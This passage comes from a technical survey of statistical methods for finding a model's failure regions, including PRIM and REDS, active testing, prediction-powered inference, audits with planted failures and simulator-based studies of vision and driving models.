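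The second step of REDS is easy in a simulator, because the tester decides how the settings vary and can draw as many new combinations as needed. A photograph collection has no known distribution to draw from. Its descriptors depend on each other, so drawing each one independently would produce combinations such as bright sunlight at midnight. The forest has no basis for labelling these combinations, and they distort the average of every strip that contains them.

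Arzamasov demonstrated the problem on a table of particle physics measurements. He trained a forest on 400 labelled rows, used it to relabel those rows with probabilities, and added 2,500 more rows labelled by the forest. PRIM found better boxes than it did from the original 400 rows when the extra rows were real ones whose labels he had set aside, but clearly worse boxes when he drew their values uniformly from each column's range. Real unlabelled photographs are thus the natural choice for the extra rows, provided a machine can describe them.

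If there are no unlabelled examples, the tester can estimate the distribution from the labelled ones. Arzamasov tried several ways of doing this on 18 tables of measured data, none of them about the errors of a vision model. One method that worked well was to draw new points from small bell curves centred on the real ones. Combined with a random forest, it gave a median quality at least as high as plain PRIM's in 66 of 72 combinations of table and sample size. On several tables, it needed only an eighth to a quarter as many labels to match plain PRIM. Results also depended on the second model, and naive Bayes, a simple classifier that treats descriptors as independent, did worst.

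REDS also turns the forest's mistakes into rules. Suppose that three of the five snowy images in the search set are errors by chance. The forest may then predict a high error rate for snow, and PRIM may find "snow" as a clean rule supported by hundreds of new points. The rule lacks the usual signs of a weak finding because the new points contain so little noise. A region with 2% of 100,000 new points contains 2,000 points, and a significance test that treated their labels as real would give a tiny p-value for a pattern that may rest on 20 images. The tester therefore needs a confirmation set that neither the forest nor PRIM has used.

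Relabelling a collection cannot add kinds of failure that it lacks. *GH-ESD* (2025), which presents a method for finding failure regions in tasks such as object detection, notes that statistical analysis may miss failures that are too rare in the test collection.

### Choosing which images to label

Once a search has produced a candidate region, the tester can label only images inside it instead of a random sample, provided the descriptors of the unlabelled images are known. The planned test at the start of this section then takes 25 labels instead of 1,250. For ten candidate regions with a Bonferroni correction, the exact requirement is 44 images from each, or 440 labels in all. A pool of about 2,200 images with known descriptors would contain about 44 from a region with 2% support. Targeted labelling works only for descriptors, such as brightness, that do not depend on the missing label.

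*Active testing* extends the idea to estimating a model's overall error rate. A second model predicts where the tested model is likely to be wrong, and the tester labels more images there. Errors are then overrepresented in the sample, so the tester weights each label to correct for this. Suppose a tester suspects 20% of the images, and the true error rate is 30% among these and 5% among the rest, or 10% overall. If half of 1,000 labels go to each group, the sample will contain about 175 errors, a raw error rate of 17.5%, compared with about 100 errors in a random sample. Giving each suspected image a weight of 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 and each other image a weight of 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 brings the estimate back to 10%.

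In practice the tester often picks images one at a time and updates the second model along the way. The weights then have to allow for the changing probabilities and the shrinking pool. Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Active Testing*, build on an estimator called LURE (levelled unbiased risk estimator), which gives the $m$-th of $M$ labels from a pool of $N$ images the weight

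$$1 - \frac{r_m-1}{r_m}\cdot\frac{N-M}{N-m}$$

where $r_m$ is the probability with which the tester picked that image, divided by its probability under a random choice among the images still unlabelled. If every remaining image was equally likely, the weight is 1. If the image was twice as likely as under random choice and the pool is large, the weight is about one half. The weighted average error is then right on average, whatever the second model got wrong. A bad second model only makes it noisier.

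PRIM can use such a sample if it computes weighted error rates in its strips. Without the weights, a strip full of suspected images would show an inflated error rate, so PRIM would partly rediscover what the tester already suspected. The extra errors help the search, but heavily weighted images add noise, and regions where the second model predicts few errors get fewer labels than they would in a random sample.

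The savings in labels are moderate when the tester wants an overall error rate. *Neyman allocation*, a classical rule from survey sampling, assigns labels to each group in proportion to its size times the standard deviation of its outcomes. In the example, 34% of the labels would go to the suspected images, and the tester would need 21% fewer labels for the same precision. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) reports a similar saving in a real test, where a smaller language model guided the choice of exam questions for a larger one. There, 144 labels gave the same precision as 200 random ones, or 28% fewer. The method also reduced the error on benchmarks that combine images and text. Choosing what to label takes computing time, which *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) calls a significant barrier for large models. It proposes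 ways to train and run the guiding model with less computation.

Choosing which examples to label can also reduce the number of descriptor labels needed. In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025) assumed that the correct answers were known and asked an annotator only whether an example belonged to a particular group. A classifier learned the group from these replies, and the annotator was then asked about an example the classifier was unsure of. After 250 replies, drawn from a pool of 12,504 online comments, the best classifier identified members of one group with 85.8% accuracy. That figure is hard to interpret without the size of the group, since always answering "no" is 80% accurate for a group that makes up 20% of the data. Groups defined by identity, such as comments about women, took a few hundred replies to learn, while results for some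 groups defined by readers' reactions barely improved with up to 1,000. The data were text, and people had defined the groups beforehand, so the experiment does not show that the method would discover an unknown weakness in a vision model.

### Adding predicted labels without trusting them

*Prediction-powered inference* combines a few true labels with many predicted ones. Suppose a second model predicts, for each image, whether the tested model is wrong. With $n$ labelled and $N$ unlabelled images, the estimated error rate is

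$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \tilde f_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(Y_i - f_i)$$

The first term is the average prediction on the unlabelled images. The second corrects for how far off the predictions are on average, measured on the labelled images, where $Y_i$ is 1 for a true error and $f_i$ is the prediction.

Chen, Guo and Li (2026) worked out how much this reduces the number of true labels needed in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*. They used a refined version of the method that gives the predictions less weight when they are poor. With many more unlabelled images than labelled ones, the number of true labels needed falls by a fraction of about $R^2$, the squared correlation between predictions and true outcomes. A correlation of 0.7 roughly halves the number. They checked their formulas in simulations and applied them to three medical problems, one involving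 photographs of skin lesions.

For yes-or-no errors, $R^2$ depends on how common the errors are. The table applies their formulas to a hypothetical second model that catches 70% of the errors and wrongly flags 10% of the correct answers.

| True error rate | Rate according to predictions alone | True labels saved |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 28% | 38% |
| 10% | 16% | 24% |
| 2% | 11% | 7% |

The predictions help less when the tested model is better. The correction matters because, in the middle column, predictions alone would shrink the gap between the region and the average from 20 percentage points to 12.

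The predictions are less useful if the second model shares the first model's weakness, which is plausible when both learned from similar photographs. If the second model catches only 30% of the errors in the failure region, it predicts an error rate of 16% there, about the same as its figure for the whole collection. Someone relying on the predictions would conclude that the region is normal. The corrected estimate still averages 30%, but the reduction in labels needed in the region drops to 6%.

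REDS makes no such correction, and adding one to each strip would lose much of the method's benefit. In the earlier example with 1,000 labels, the first strips hold 50 labelled images each, and corrected predictions from the second model in the table would reduce the noise in an irrelevant strip from 5.2 percentage points to about 4.3. In the five-input example, the forest reduced the error far more, from 6.0 points to 1.4, because its estimates were much less noisy, though somewhat biased. This suggests using the uncorrected forest to search for regions and corrected predictions to estimate their error rates.

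Ashouritaklimi and colleagues combine predicted labels with active testing. They take the predicted loss minus its pool average, subtract λ times this difference from each true loss, and then apply the LURE weights. The estimate is right on average for any fixed λ. The method also changes which images are chosen for labeling, since labels are now most useful where the true loss is likely to differ from the predicted loss. Setting λ to 1 reduces the noise if the correlation between the true-loss and predicted-loss parts of the estimate is above about 0.5, and setting it to ½ does so above about 0.25. Below these thresholds, using the predictions adds noise. On tabular data and image classification tasks, the method estimated the overall loss more accurately than earlier methods.

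A search that returns many regions leaves few true labels for each. In *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research*, Emmenegger, Stahler and Podimata (2026) use labels from related groups to recalibrate the predictions for each group, but still draw a separate conclusion about each one. In a large study with human annotators, this made the confidence intervals substantially narrower when labels were scarce.

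## Audits with planted failures and with none

A tester can check a search method by planting a known failure and seeing whether the search finds it, or by removing every real pattern and counting what the search still reports. Two recent experiments do this, one with tabular data about people and the other with a language model's errors. Both search over named conditions, as a search over image descriptors does, but they don't use images or test how well a machine can supply those descriptors.

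### A planted failure in census data

*SubROC* (Siegl, Coşkun and colleagues, 2025) looks for regions where a classifier ranks examples in the wrong order. The classifier gives each example a number between 0 and 1, which should be high for one class (the positives) and low for the other (the negatives). The *ROC AUC* is the probability that a randomly chosen positive gets a higher number than a randomly chosen negative. It is 1 for a perfect ranking, 0.5 for guessing and 0 for a completely reversed ranking. A region's basic score is the ROC AUC of the whole table minus that of the region.

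Used alone, this score favours tiny regions dominated by one class. In a plain search of Adult, a census table for predicting who earns more than $50,000 a year, the top-ranked region was a group of 20 people in their early thirties with a vocational degree and no family at home. Nineteen belonged to one class and one to the other. The classifier ranked that one person incorrectly against each of the other nineteen, so the region's ROC AUC was 0.

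SubROC therefore weights the score by size and balance:

$$n^{\alpha}\cdot b^{\beta}\cdot(\text{AUC}_{\text{all}}-\text{AUC}_{\text{region}})$$

Here $n$ is the number of rows in the region, and $b$ is the size of its smaller class divided by that of its larger one. With both exponents at 1, the group of 20 scores 20 × 1/19 × 0.83, or about 0.9. The group of 5,280 married people, whose ROC AUC is 0.75 against 0.83 overall, scores 334. SubROC also subtracts the highest score among a region's simpler versions, so an extra condition helps only if it raises the score.

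Siegl and colleagues split each table at random into four equal parts, one each for training the classifier, searching for regions, testing the regions and a final evaluation. To test a region, they draw 1,000 random subsets of the third part with the same size and class balance as the region. The p-value is the share of these subsets whose ROC AUC is at least as low as the region's. They then use the Benjamini-Yekutieli procedure to correct for the number of regions.

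The table compares the plain search with the full method. Average sizes are for the top five regions.

| Table | Rows in total | Plain: average size | Plain: passed | Full: average size | Full: passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census-Income | 199,523 | 25 | 1 of 5 | 6,753 | 99 of 100 |
| Adult | 48,842 | 27 | 0 of 5 | 6,492 | 77 of 100 |
| Bank marketing | 45,211 | 22 | 0 of 5 | 311 | 22 of 100 |
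| Credit cards | 30,000 | 24 | 0 of 5 | 1,506 | 38 of 100 |

The full method discards regions that fail the test before it picks its top five, so all five passed on Adult. The number that passed out of 100 candidates is more informative. It was 77 with the full method and 14 when Siegl and colleagues applied the same test to the plain search's top 100 regions. On the bank and credit card tables, none of the plain search's top 100 passed.

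Some regions that pass are of little use. An appendix lists five regions for Adult, which average 4,403 rows and so probably come from a different run. The fifth, "capital gain below 114", contains 91% of the people in the search set, and its ROC AUC is 0.81 instead of 0.83. Van Leeuwen and Ukkonen's objection to comparing regions with random subsets applies here.

The test is also less strict than it looks, because 1,000 random subsets are too few to measure the small p-values it requires. With 100 regions, the Benjamini-Yekutieli limit for the smallest p-value is about 0.0001. A region with a true p-value of 0.001 beats all 1,000 subsets 37% of the time, and it then passes with an estimated p-value of 0. Drawing more subsets would solve this.

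Siegl and colleagues repeated the searches with two other measures of ranking. The *average ranking loss* is the average number of negatives that the classifier ranked above each positive. The *PR AUC* summarises the share of top-ranked examples that are positives. On the four tables with fewer than 2,500 rows to search, the full method found 483 regions across the three measures, and only five passed.

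These nearly empty results had different causes. On a table of mushrooms, the classifier was almost perfect and had almost no weakness of this kind to find. Even the plain search's worst regions had practically the same ROC AUC as the whole table. On a German credit table with 250 rows to search, the ROC AUC in the plain search's top five regions was on average 0.74 below the overall value, but these regions held only about 23 people each, and none passed. The credit model may have had several weaknesses that the data were too few to establish.

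Siegl and colleagues planted a failure in the Adult dataset by reversing the classifier's ranking within a random region of 54 rows, about 0.5% of the search set. This lowered the region's ROC AUC from 0.90 to 0.10. When the search used ROC AUC, the full method put two close matches to the region at the top of its list under all three weightings they tried. The plain search missed the region, probably because groups of 20 or 30 people with an ROC AUC near 0 ranked above it.

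The choice of weights still matters. With both exponents at 0.3, the planted region scores about 1.6, compared with 1.0 for married people. With both at 1, the planted region scores about 10, far below the 56 for "capital gain below 114". A tester worried about small, severe failures should therefore also run the search with low weights.

Searches using the other two measures, average ranking loss and PR AUC, missed the planted region, and none of their top ten regions had a Jaccard similarity with it above 0.1. The planted region has about 11 negatives, so its average ranking loss cannot exceed about 11, while the loss in the whole table is 477. The region therefore looks better than average however badly the classifier does there. PR AUC depends on the mix of classes. It fell only to 0.62 in the planted region, where 80% of the rows are positives, but it can fall to 0.02 in a region with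 few positives. A search can therefore miss even a nearly complete reversal if its measure of error does not suit the region.

### Decoys for a language model's errors

In *Measurement Under Selection*, Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026) audit the errors of the language model Claude Haiku 4.5 with a procedure called JANUS. The tester fixes a list of yes/no descriptors before looking at any errors.

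1. Divide the examples into a search set and a confirmation set.
2. In the search set, compute each descriptor's difference in error rate between the examples that have the property and those that do not.
3. Make *decoys*. For each one, pick a descriptor at random and shuffle its yes/no values among the examples, then compute the same difference.
4. Choose the lowest threshold at which the estimated share of false findings is at most 10%, and keep the descriptors that reach it.
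5. Report a descriptor only if the difference in the confirmation set has the same direction and is at least ten percentage points, with enough examples on both sides.

With $L$ descriptors and $K$ decoys, of which $R$ and $D$ reach the threshold, the estimate in step 4 is

$$\frac{(L/K)\,D}{R}$$

Unlike the permutation test described earlier, JANUS shuffles each descriptor separately, so it loses the overlaps between descriptors, and it does not guarantee a limit on false findings.

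Repantis and colleagues first tried JANUS on 160 questions with a built-in difficulty. Each question asked for a code in a set of linked tables, and half of them needed three lookups instead of one to get from a project to its code. The model got 65% of these wrong, compared with 7.5% of the others. JANUS confirmed six of the ten descriptors, five of which were versions of "needs three lookups". *HiBug2* reports a similar overlap between failures on images, where repairing one failure region also improved a model on other regions that shared a condition with it.

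JANUS confirmed nothing on two public question sets, MuSiQue and LongBench v2. Benjamini-Hochberg with the same confirmation step gave the same results on all three sets. SliceLine, which has no such step, found a region of LongBench v2 with an error rate of 93%, compared with 51% overall.

To measure false reports, Repantis and colleagues shuffled the errors 50,000 times for each audit, so that any pattern found was false. They then simulated audits of the same sizes with one real pattern. Half the examples had a certain property, and the error rate was 40% for examples without it and higher for those with it. The table gives the chance of at least one false report before and after the confirmation step.

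| Audit | Examples | False report, Benjamini-Hochberg | False report, JANUS | True 15-point difference confirmed | Difference needed for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table lookups | 160 | 5.4%, 1.4% | 11.0%, 3.3% | 8.7% | 36–37 points |
| MuSiQue | 150 | 6.6%, 1.6% | 9.9%, 2.6% | 9.7% | 36–37 points |
| LongBench v2 | 115 | 4.6%, 1.4% | 23.0%, 8.5% | 3.8% | 46–47 points |

JANUS made more false reports than Benjamini-Hochberg in every audit, and by far the most on LongBench v2, where it had 41 descriptors and only 100 decoys. JANUS estimates the share of false findings as zero if no decoy reaches the threshold. So when there is nothing to find, it selects a real descriptor whenever that descriptor has the largest of the 141 differences, which happens with a probability of 41/141, or 29%, if the differences are similar. This calculation ignores ties and overlaps, and the measured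 rate was somewhat lower, at 23%. With 1,000 decoys, the measured rate fell to 9.8%. Decoys are quick to compute, so a tester has little reason to use only 100.

### What an empty result means

An audit this small will probably confirm no region, whether or not the model has a moderate weakness. With MuSiQue's 150 examples, JANUS confirms nothing in 97.4% of audits where there is no pattern, and it fails to confirm a true 15-point difference in 90.3%. If a tester gives such a difference a 50% probability before the audit, an empty result should lower it only to about 48%. The same result is good evidence against a very large weakness, since it would lower the probability of a 37-point difference from 50% to about 17%.

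A confirmed region can be weak evidence too. With the LongBench v2 settings, JANUS makes a false report in 8.5% of audits with no pattern, but it confirms a true 15-point difference in only 3.8% of audits that have one. The two figures come from different simulations, so the comparison is rough. Still, a tester with 115 examples who gets one confirmed region should check it on new examples.

The confirmation step removes some impressive results. In a separate analysis of LongBench v2, 20 of 34 descriptors showed a difference of at least ten points in the search set, but only one exceeded 95% of the decoys. The model's error rate was 36 points lower on texts dense with named entities in the search set, but the gap was five points in the confirmation set. Repantis and colleagues point out that this drop is consistent with selection having exaggerated the initial difference and does not show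 that the true difference is zero.

Some real differences cannot be confirmed reliably even with more data, because JANUS requires at least ten points in the confirmation set. A true difference of exactly ten points passes about half the time however many examples there are, and a smaller one passes less and less often as the set grows. For larger differences, Repantis and colleagues give an approximate number of confirmation examples:

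$$n \approx \frac{z^2}{(\delta-c)^2}\left[\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{\pi}+\frac{p_0(1-p_0)}{1-\pi}\right]$$

The error rates inside and outside the region are $p_1$ and $p_0$, their difference is $\delta$, the region's share of the examples is $\pi$, and $c$ is the required minimum difference of ten points. For an 80% chance of passing, $z$ is 0.84. With error rates of 40% and 55% and half the examples in the region, the formula gives about 280 confirmation examples. The three audits had 60 to 80. If a vision model fails on 10% of images outside a region and 30% inside it, and the region holds 2% of the images, the formula gives about 750 confirmation examples. These figures cover only the confirmation step, and the search must also select the region first.

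An audit may also miss a weakness because the relevant condition was not among the candidates. In 141 of the 150 MuSiQue questions, the supporting paragraphs were separated, which left only nine questions for comparison, so Repantis and colleagues excluded that descriptor. In a small set of street photographs, "snow" or "wheelchair" would be excluded for the same reason. An audit that reports no failure region should list the conditions it excluded, since it has not tested them.

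One way to reduce the risk of missing a real difference is to make fewer comparisons. *meval* (2025) presents a toolbox for analysing model performance that compares each subgroup only with the one that differs from it on every attribute, instead of testing every pair. Young women, for example, would be compared with older men, which leaves one test per group.

Errors can also have a pattern that none of the descriptors capture. *When AI and Experts Agree on Error* (2026) examined skin images that several models all misclassified. In 100,000 random shuffles, the number of images that every model got wrong never came close to the observed number. This rules out chance, but it does not identify a condition that the images share. A search over age, body site and camera type could find nothing that explains errors like these.

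When an audit finds no weakness, the most useful thing to report is how large a weakness it could have missed. Suppose a test set has 120 pedestrians, 12 of them far away in the dark, and the detector finds all 12. If the tester chose this region in advance, the 95% upper limit on its miss rate is 22%. For regions chosen after seeing the results, the tester can use the simultaneous upper bounds of Cherian and Candès, but these would be very wide with so few images.

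### Rules tried on new patients

A confirmation set taken at random from the same collection can show whether a rule succeeded by luck, but not whether it works on people from a different group. In *Expert-Guided Subgroup Discovery* (2011, first published in 2002), Gamberger and Lavrač describe a medical case where this difference mattered. They used beam search on the records of 238 patients in Zagreb to find rules for coronary heart disease, and a medical expert selected five. The expert then tried the rules on 70 new people from the same hospital, 50 with the disease and 20 without.

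In the table, "detected" is the share of people with the disease who meet the rule, and "false alarms" is the share of people without it who do.

| Rule | Detected, original | False alarms, original | Detected, new | False alarms, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men over 46 with a family history | 47.5% | 26.8% | 84.8% | 77.8% |
| Women over 63 with body mass index over 25 | 48.4% | 6.7% | 41.2% | 27.3% |
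| Cholesterol over 6.1, age over 53, body mass index under 30 | 28.8% | 9.4% | 36.0% | 20.0% |
| Cholesterol over 5.6, fibrinogen over 3.7, body mass index under 30 | 32.4% | 12.6% | 42.0% | 15.0% |
| Thickened left heart chamber | 23.4% | 5.5% | 82.0% | 40.0% |

Detection rose for four of the five rules, and false alarms rose for all of them. Gamberger and Lavrač consider the rules successful, since about 90% of the new patients with the disease met at least one. However, at least ten of the 20 people without it did too, since the percentages imply that seven healthy men met the first rule and three healthy women met the second.

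The rule for men was almost useless in the new group. It selected 28 of the 33 men with the disease and seven of the nine without it, so 80% of the men it selected were ill, compared with 79% of all the men. It had selected ill men 1.8 times as often as healthy ones in the original data, but only 1.1 times as often in the new group. This ratio also fell for three of the other rules, and rose slightly, from 2.6 to 2.8, for the one listed fourth in the table. Because the new group had only 20 healthy people, the new false alarm rates are all rough estimates.

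Chance patterns in the original data would explain the falling ratios, but not why the share of patients with a thickened heart chamber rose from 23% to 82%. The new patients probably differed from the original ones, for example in how advanced their disease was. Similarly, if a vision model is tested in one city and used in another, a failure region found in the first city may still contain many errors in the second, but no longer have a much higher error rate than the other images.

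### The same tests on images

*Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (2022) plants failures in image models too, because calculating a false discovery rate requires knowing every true weakness. A collection of ordinary photographs does not provide that knowledge.

Some image tools include a filter against chance findings. *GH-ESD*, for example, starts from written guesses about a model's weaknesses. One version of its filter keeps a guess only if errors become more common as images match it more closely, with a rank correlation of at least 0.5 and a p-value below 0.05. A tester still needs to know how often such a filter lets a false weakness through.

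On any image collection, the tester can measure how often the search reports false regions, without new labels, by shuffling the errors, running the whole search and counting the regions it reports. If a language model is given the errors before it proposes descriptors, the tester has to shuffle them before that step. Otherwise the descriptors already contain information about the real errors, and the count no longer measures the complete procedure's false reports.

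## Rules learned from driving simulators

The language-model audits described above had too few examples to confirm a moderate weakness. A tester who works in a driving simulator can make more, with the descriptors and correct answers already recorded. After a search produces a rule, the tester can render 500 new scenes that satisfy it and count the failures. If the model fails on half of them, the estimated failure rate has a standard deviation of 2.2 percentage points, however rare such scenes were in the original data. The tester can also remove one condition at a time and render new scenes to find out whether each condition matters.

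### An object detector in a video game

Kim, Pasareanu and colleagues (2019), in *A Programmatic and Semantic Approach to Explaining and Debugging Neural Network Based Object Detectors*, applied this approach to SqueezeDet, a neural network that detects cars. They trained it on 10,000 images from the video game Grand Theft Auto V and tested it in four traffic situations from the same game. They described each situation in SCENIC, a programming language for defining ranges of scenes. The first program, for example, places a car on a striped traffic island, 5 to 20 metres from the camera, between 6:00 and 18:00, and lets the weather and the car's model and colour vary. Each run of the program draws one scene at random from this range, and the game renders it.

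For each situation, they generated 950 images to search for rules and another 950 to check them. They graded each image with the F1 score:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}$$

Here $TP$ is the number of cars detected, $FP$ the number of false detections and $FN$ the number of cars missed. An image counted as a failure if it scored 0.8 or lower. In a scene with one car, any mistake is a failure, since a single false detection lowers the score to 0.67. In a scene with four cars, the detector can miss one and still score 0.86. The failure rates of the four situations are therefore not comparable. In the last situation, the detector can miss the car cutting in front of the camera and still pass.

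Some of the rules came from decision trees and others from *anchors*, a method that starts from one example and looks for conditions under which the prediction almost always stays the same. Rendering a scene for every trial would have taken too long, so Kim and colleagues trained a random forest to predict failures from the descriptors and applied anchors to the forest, much as REDS puts a forest between the labels and PRIM. They also ran both methods with extra information about which of the detector's neurons were active. This gave four failure rules for each situation, and they rendered 500 new images for each rule. The table shows the best rule in each situation.

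| Situation | Failures, original scenes | Best failure rule | Failures, new images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car crossing a traffic island | 34.7% | Within 8.84 m, west of a line on the map, model "Pranger" | 87.2% |
| One car partly hiding another | 27.7% | After 7:30, weather not "neutral", nearer car within 11.3 m | 44.9% |
| Three cars merging, low sun ahead | 38.3% | Before 8:00, weather "neutral", limits on one car's heading and another's colour | 83.4% |
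| Four cars, one cutting in | 10.4% | Particular models for three cars, three limits on their colours | 57.3% |

Fourteen of the sixteen rules produced a higher failure rate than the original scenes, and the other two produced a slightly lower one. The 950 images used for checking had done little to separate good failure rules from bad ones, because some rules matched none of the failures in those images.

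The third rule makes sense because Kim and colleagues had chosen a place where the sun rises in front of the camera. The fourth is much harder to use. The game offers fourteen car models, and if the program draws models and colours evenly, only about one scene in 180,000 satisfies the rule. Such scenes account for about 0.003% of the failures in that situation. The rule is this narrow because the search ranked rules by failure rate first and size second. The paper reports that the best failure rules cover 69% to 96% of the feature space, but this can't be the share of scenes that satisfy them, because the first rule requires one car model out of fourteen and so applies to at most about 7% of scenes.

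Even so, the detector failed on 57% of the new images for the fourth rule. One of the car models may cause most of these failures, and the colour limits may be irrelevant. A tester could check this by rendering another 500 images without the colour limits. The paper does not report such an experiment.

The rules for success were shorter. On the traffic island, the detector was right in 89.4% of the scenes where the car was more than about 11 metres away, compared with 65.3% overall. It did worse on near cars, the opposite of what one would expect. Because the camera never moved, the rule gives a map coordinate instead of a distance, so it has to be converted before anyone can try it on another street. In a supplement, Kim, Gopinath and colleagues explain that the game does not give access to its map of lanes and traffic lights. They could therefore describe a car's position only in relation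 to other cars, which made the programs harder to read.

A simulator's record of a scene can also be incomplete. In the second situation, the game placed pedestrians near the camera although the program specified none, and the detector often mistook them for cars. The game recorded nothing about these pedestrians, so no rule could include them. Kim and colleagues suspect that this is why anchors did no better than trees in this situation.

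### From real failures to simulator settings

In *Simulator-based explanation and debugging of hazard-triggering events*, Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues (2022) started from real photographs on which a model had failed. Their method, SEDE, finds simulator settings that produce similar failures and then learns rules about those settings. They tested it on three models for in-car cameras. Two classify the driver's head position into nine classes, and the third locates 27 points on the face. All three were trained on simulated faces, then on real ones.

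1. For each failing photograph, compute how much each neuron in one layer contributed to the model's answer. Put photographs with similar patterns into a cluster.
2. Start with 25 random simulator settings, and repeatedly alter and combine them, keeping those whose images come closest to the cluster's central photograph. Once all 25 images belong to the cluster, favour settings that differ from each other.
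3. Search near these images for others in the cluster on which the model fails. Then search for near copies of the failures on which it succeeds.
4. Use PART, the rule list method described earlier, to learn which settings separate the failures from the successes.
5. Render new images that satisfy the rules, and retrain the model on them.

A typical condition is that the head is turned more than 50 degrees to one side. SEDE includes the negation of all earlier rules in each later rule, so a reader can understand each rule on its own.

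The near copies help PART place its limits precisely, but they keep it from finding conditions that both groups share. If a model fails only on faces that look up, the near copies will probably look up too, and PART's rules will leave out that condition. SEDE therefore restricts every setting that PART left out to the range between its lowest and highest values among the failures. This also restricts settings that don't matter. Twenty-five values drawn evenly from a range span about 92% of it on average, so ten irrelevant settings would shrink the region to about 45% of its proper size.

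Fahmy and colleagues obtained rules for 26 of 31 clusters and rendered 500 images for each rule. The last column gives the accuracy for the worst and best rules.

| Model | Simulator | Accuracy, random simulated images | Accuracy, images that satisfy a rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head position | Simpler | 87.0% | 6.2% to 79.8% |
| Head position | More detailed | 85.2% | 34.0% to 66.6% |
| Points on the face | Simpler | 43.2% | 2.0% to 39.2% |

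For 25 of the 26 rules, accuracy was significantly lower on images that satisfied the rule than on random images. No one had to label the images by hand, but each took 20 seconds to generate with the simpler simulator and 100 seconds with the more detailed one. Searching for a single cluster took about 80 and 400 hours, respectively.

The next table shows accuracy on real photographs after retraining. HUDD, an earlier method by the same group, starts with a pool of random simulated images and picks those closest to each cluster.

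| Model | Simulator | Before | Random images | HUDD | SEDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points on the face | Simpler | 80.1% | 77.4% | 79.9% | 86.1% |
| Head position | Simpler | 51.7% | 44.3% | 45.8% | 56.2% |
| Head position | More detailed | 51.0% | 55.6% | 60.7% | 69.7% |

The gains over the original models are probably overstated. In each trial, Fahmy and colleagues retrained three times and kept the model that did best on the test photographs. The failures that guided the search also came from these photographs, and for head position, all 500 photographs show the same person. The comparison with HUDD is fairer because HUDD had the same advantages. HUDD ended up 6 to 10 points behind.

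Both early studies used models much weaker than current ones, so their failure rates don't show how often today's detectors fail. Their procedures would still work with any model.

### Explaining a single failure

A rule describes what many failures share, but an engineer with a recording of one simulated crash may want to know which parts of that scene were necessary for it. Shin and Pennada (2024), in *Towards Simplification of Failure Scenarios for Machine Learning-enabled Autonomous Systems*, define this task as finding the smallest set of things in a scene that still produces the same failure. In one of their simulated collisions, removing the roadside buildings made no difference, but changing the weather from clear to rainy prevented the crash. A tester who assumed that rain only makes driving harder would not have tried that change.

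A scene with 20 removable parts has about a million possible subsets. Simulating them all at five minutes each would take ten years. Older methods for shrinking a failing input save time by assuming, roughly, that there is one set of causes and that removing harmless parts never hides the failure. Shin and Pennada expect both assumptions to fail for driving systems, where different sets of objects may each be enough to cause the same crash. They propose guiding the search with a model that takes little compute to predict a simulation's outcome, but their paper is a plan, with no results for this search yet.

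In *Identifying and Explaining Safety-critical Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles via Key Features*, Neelofar and Aleti (2022) looked for the features that best separate safe from unsafe drives. Their larger dataset has 28,946 simulated drives by Baidu's Apollo system, described by 61 features. 45% of the drives were unsafe, partly because test designers try to provoke failures, so this share does not estimate risk on the road. Before selecting features, they discarded those that correlated only weakly with the outcome. This saves computation but can remove a feature that matters only in combination with others. In the earlier example of pedestrians whose clothing matches the background, clothing and background are each uncorrelated with the misses, so this filter would drop both.

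Other searches look for failures without describing the region of conditions where they occur. *How Do We Fail* (Delecki, Itkina and colleagues, 2022) used reinforcement learning to find likely failures of laser-based perception in rain, fog and snow. A tester could learn rules from the failures such a search collects, but would also need ordinary scenes for comparison.

### Scenario discovery

PRIM is the standard tool in *scenario discovery*, the field that REDS comes from. Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed scenario discovery in the early 2000s to find the conditions under which a policy fails in a simulation. Bryant (2009), in *Supporting Robust Decisions with Classification and Data-Mining Algorithms*, says the purpose is to help decision makers prepare for those conditions. Analysts run a model thousands of times with different assumptions about factors such as rainfall and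 population, mark the runs with bad outcomes and search for boxes that contain many of them. Uncertain Futures, an online guide, lists the 2013 California Water Plan as an application. Analysts found a scenario where the planned strategy performed poorly, then tested other strategies in that scenario.

EMA Workbench's tutorial *Performing Scenario Discovery in Python* shows how an analyst works with PRIM. It uses 882 runs of a published model with nine uncertain inputs, including the supply of biomass, and 89 of those runs had the outcome of interest. The table shows three boxes from the session. Its third column, which policy analysts call *density*, corresponds to the error rate in a search for model failures.

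| Inputs with limits | Runs in the box | Share with the outcome | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 45 | 100% | 51% |
| 4 | 87 | 77% | 75% |
| 3 | 95 | 72% | 76% |

PRIM ended its search at the first box, but the analyst chose the second, from earlier in the trajectory, and repeated the search on ten resamples of the data. Three of the second box's limits reappeared in all ten resamples, and the fourth, on the cost of cellulosic fuel, reappeared in nine. Resamples share most of their data, so a chance pattern can reappear in nearly all of them. A significance test gave the fourth limit a p-value of 0.16, so the analyst dropped it. This added eight runs to the box, one of which had the outcome of interest. The analyst then looked for a second box among the remaining runs, but the best candidate had a density of 35%, below the required 80%.

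ter Horst, Steinmann and Kwakkel (2026), in *Evaluating rule induction algorithms for scenario discovery*, compared PRIM with two kinds of decision tree on 10,000 artificial points, some of them mislabelled near the edges of the target region. On a tilted rectangle, PRIM's single box reached 79% coverage and 80% density. CART reached 70% and 86% but needed three boxes. HHCART(D), a tree that can cut at an angle, reached 80% and 84% with two regions, each bounded by weighted sums of the inputs. They concluded that PRIM remains the best choice for this work, mainly because its boxes are simple and the analyst can choose among them. They picked the PRIM boxes by hand, however, and two inputs with 10,000 points make a much easier problem than most vision tests.

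### PRIM has apparently not been tried on vision

No published study appears to have run PRIM on the errors of a vision model, either in a simulator or on photographs. The closest work uses decision trees, anchors or PART. Arzamasov and Böhm ran PRIM on simulated data that included no images.

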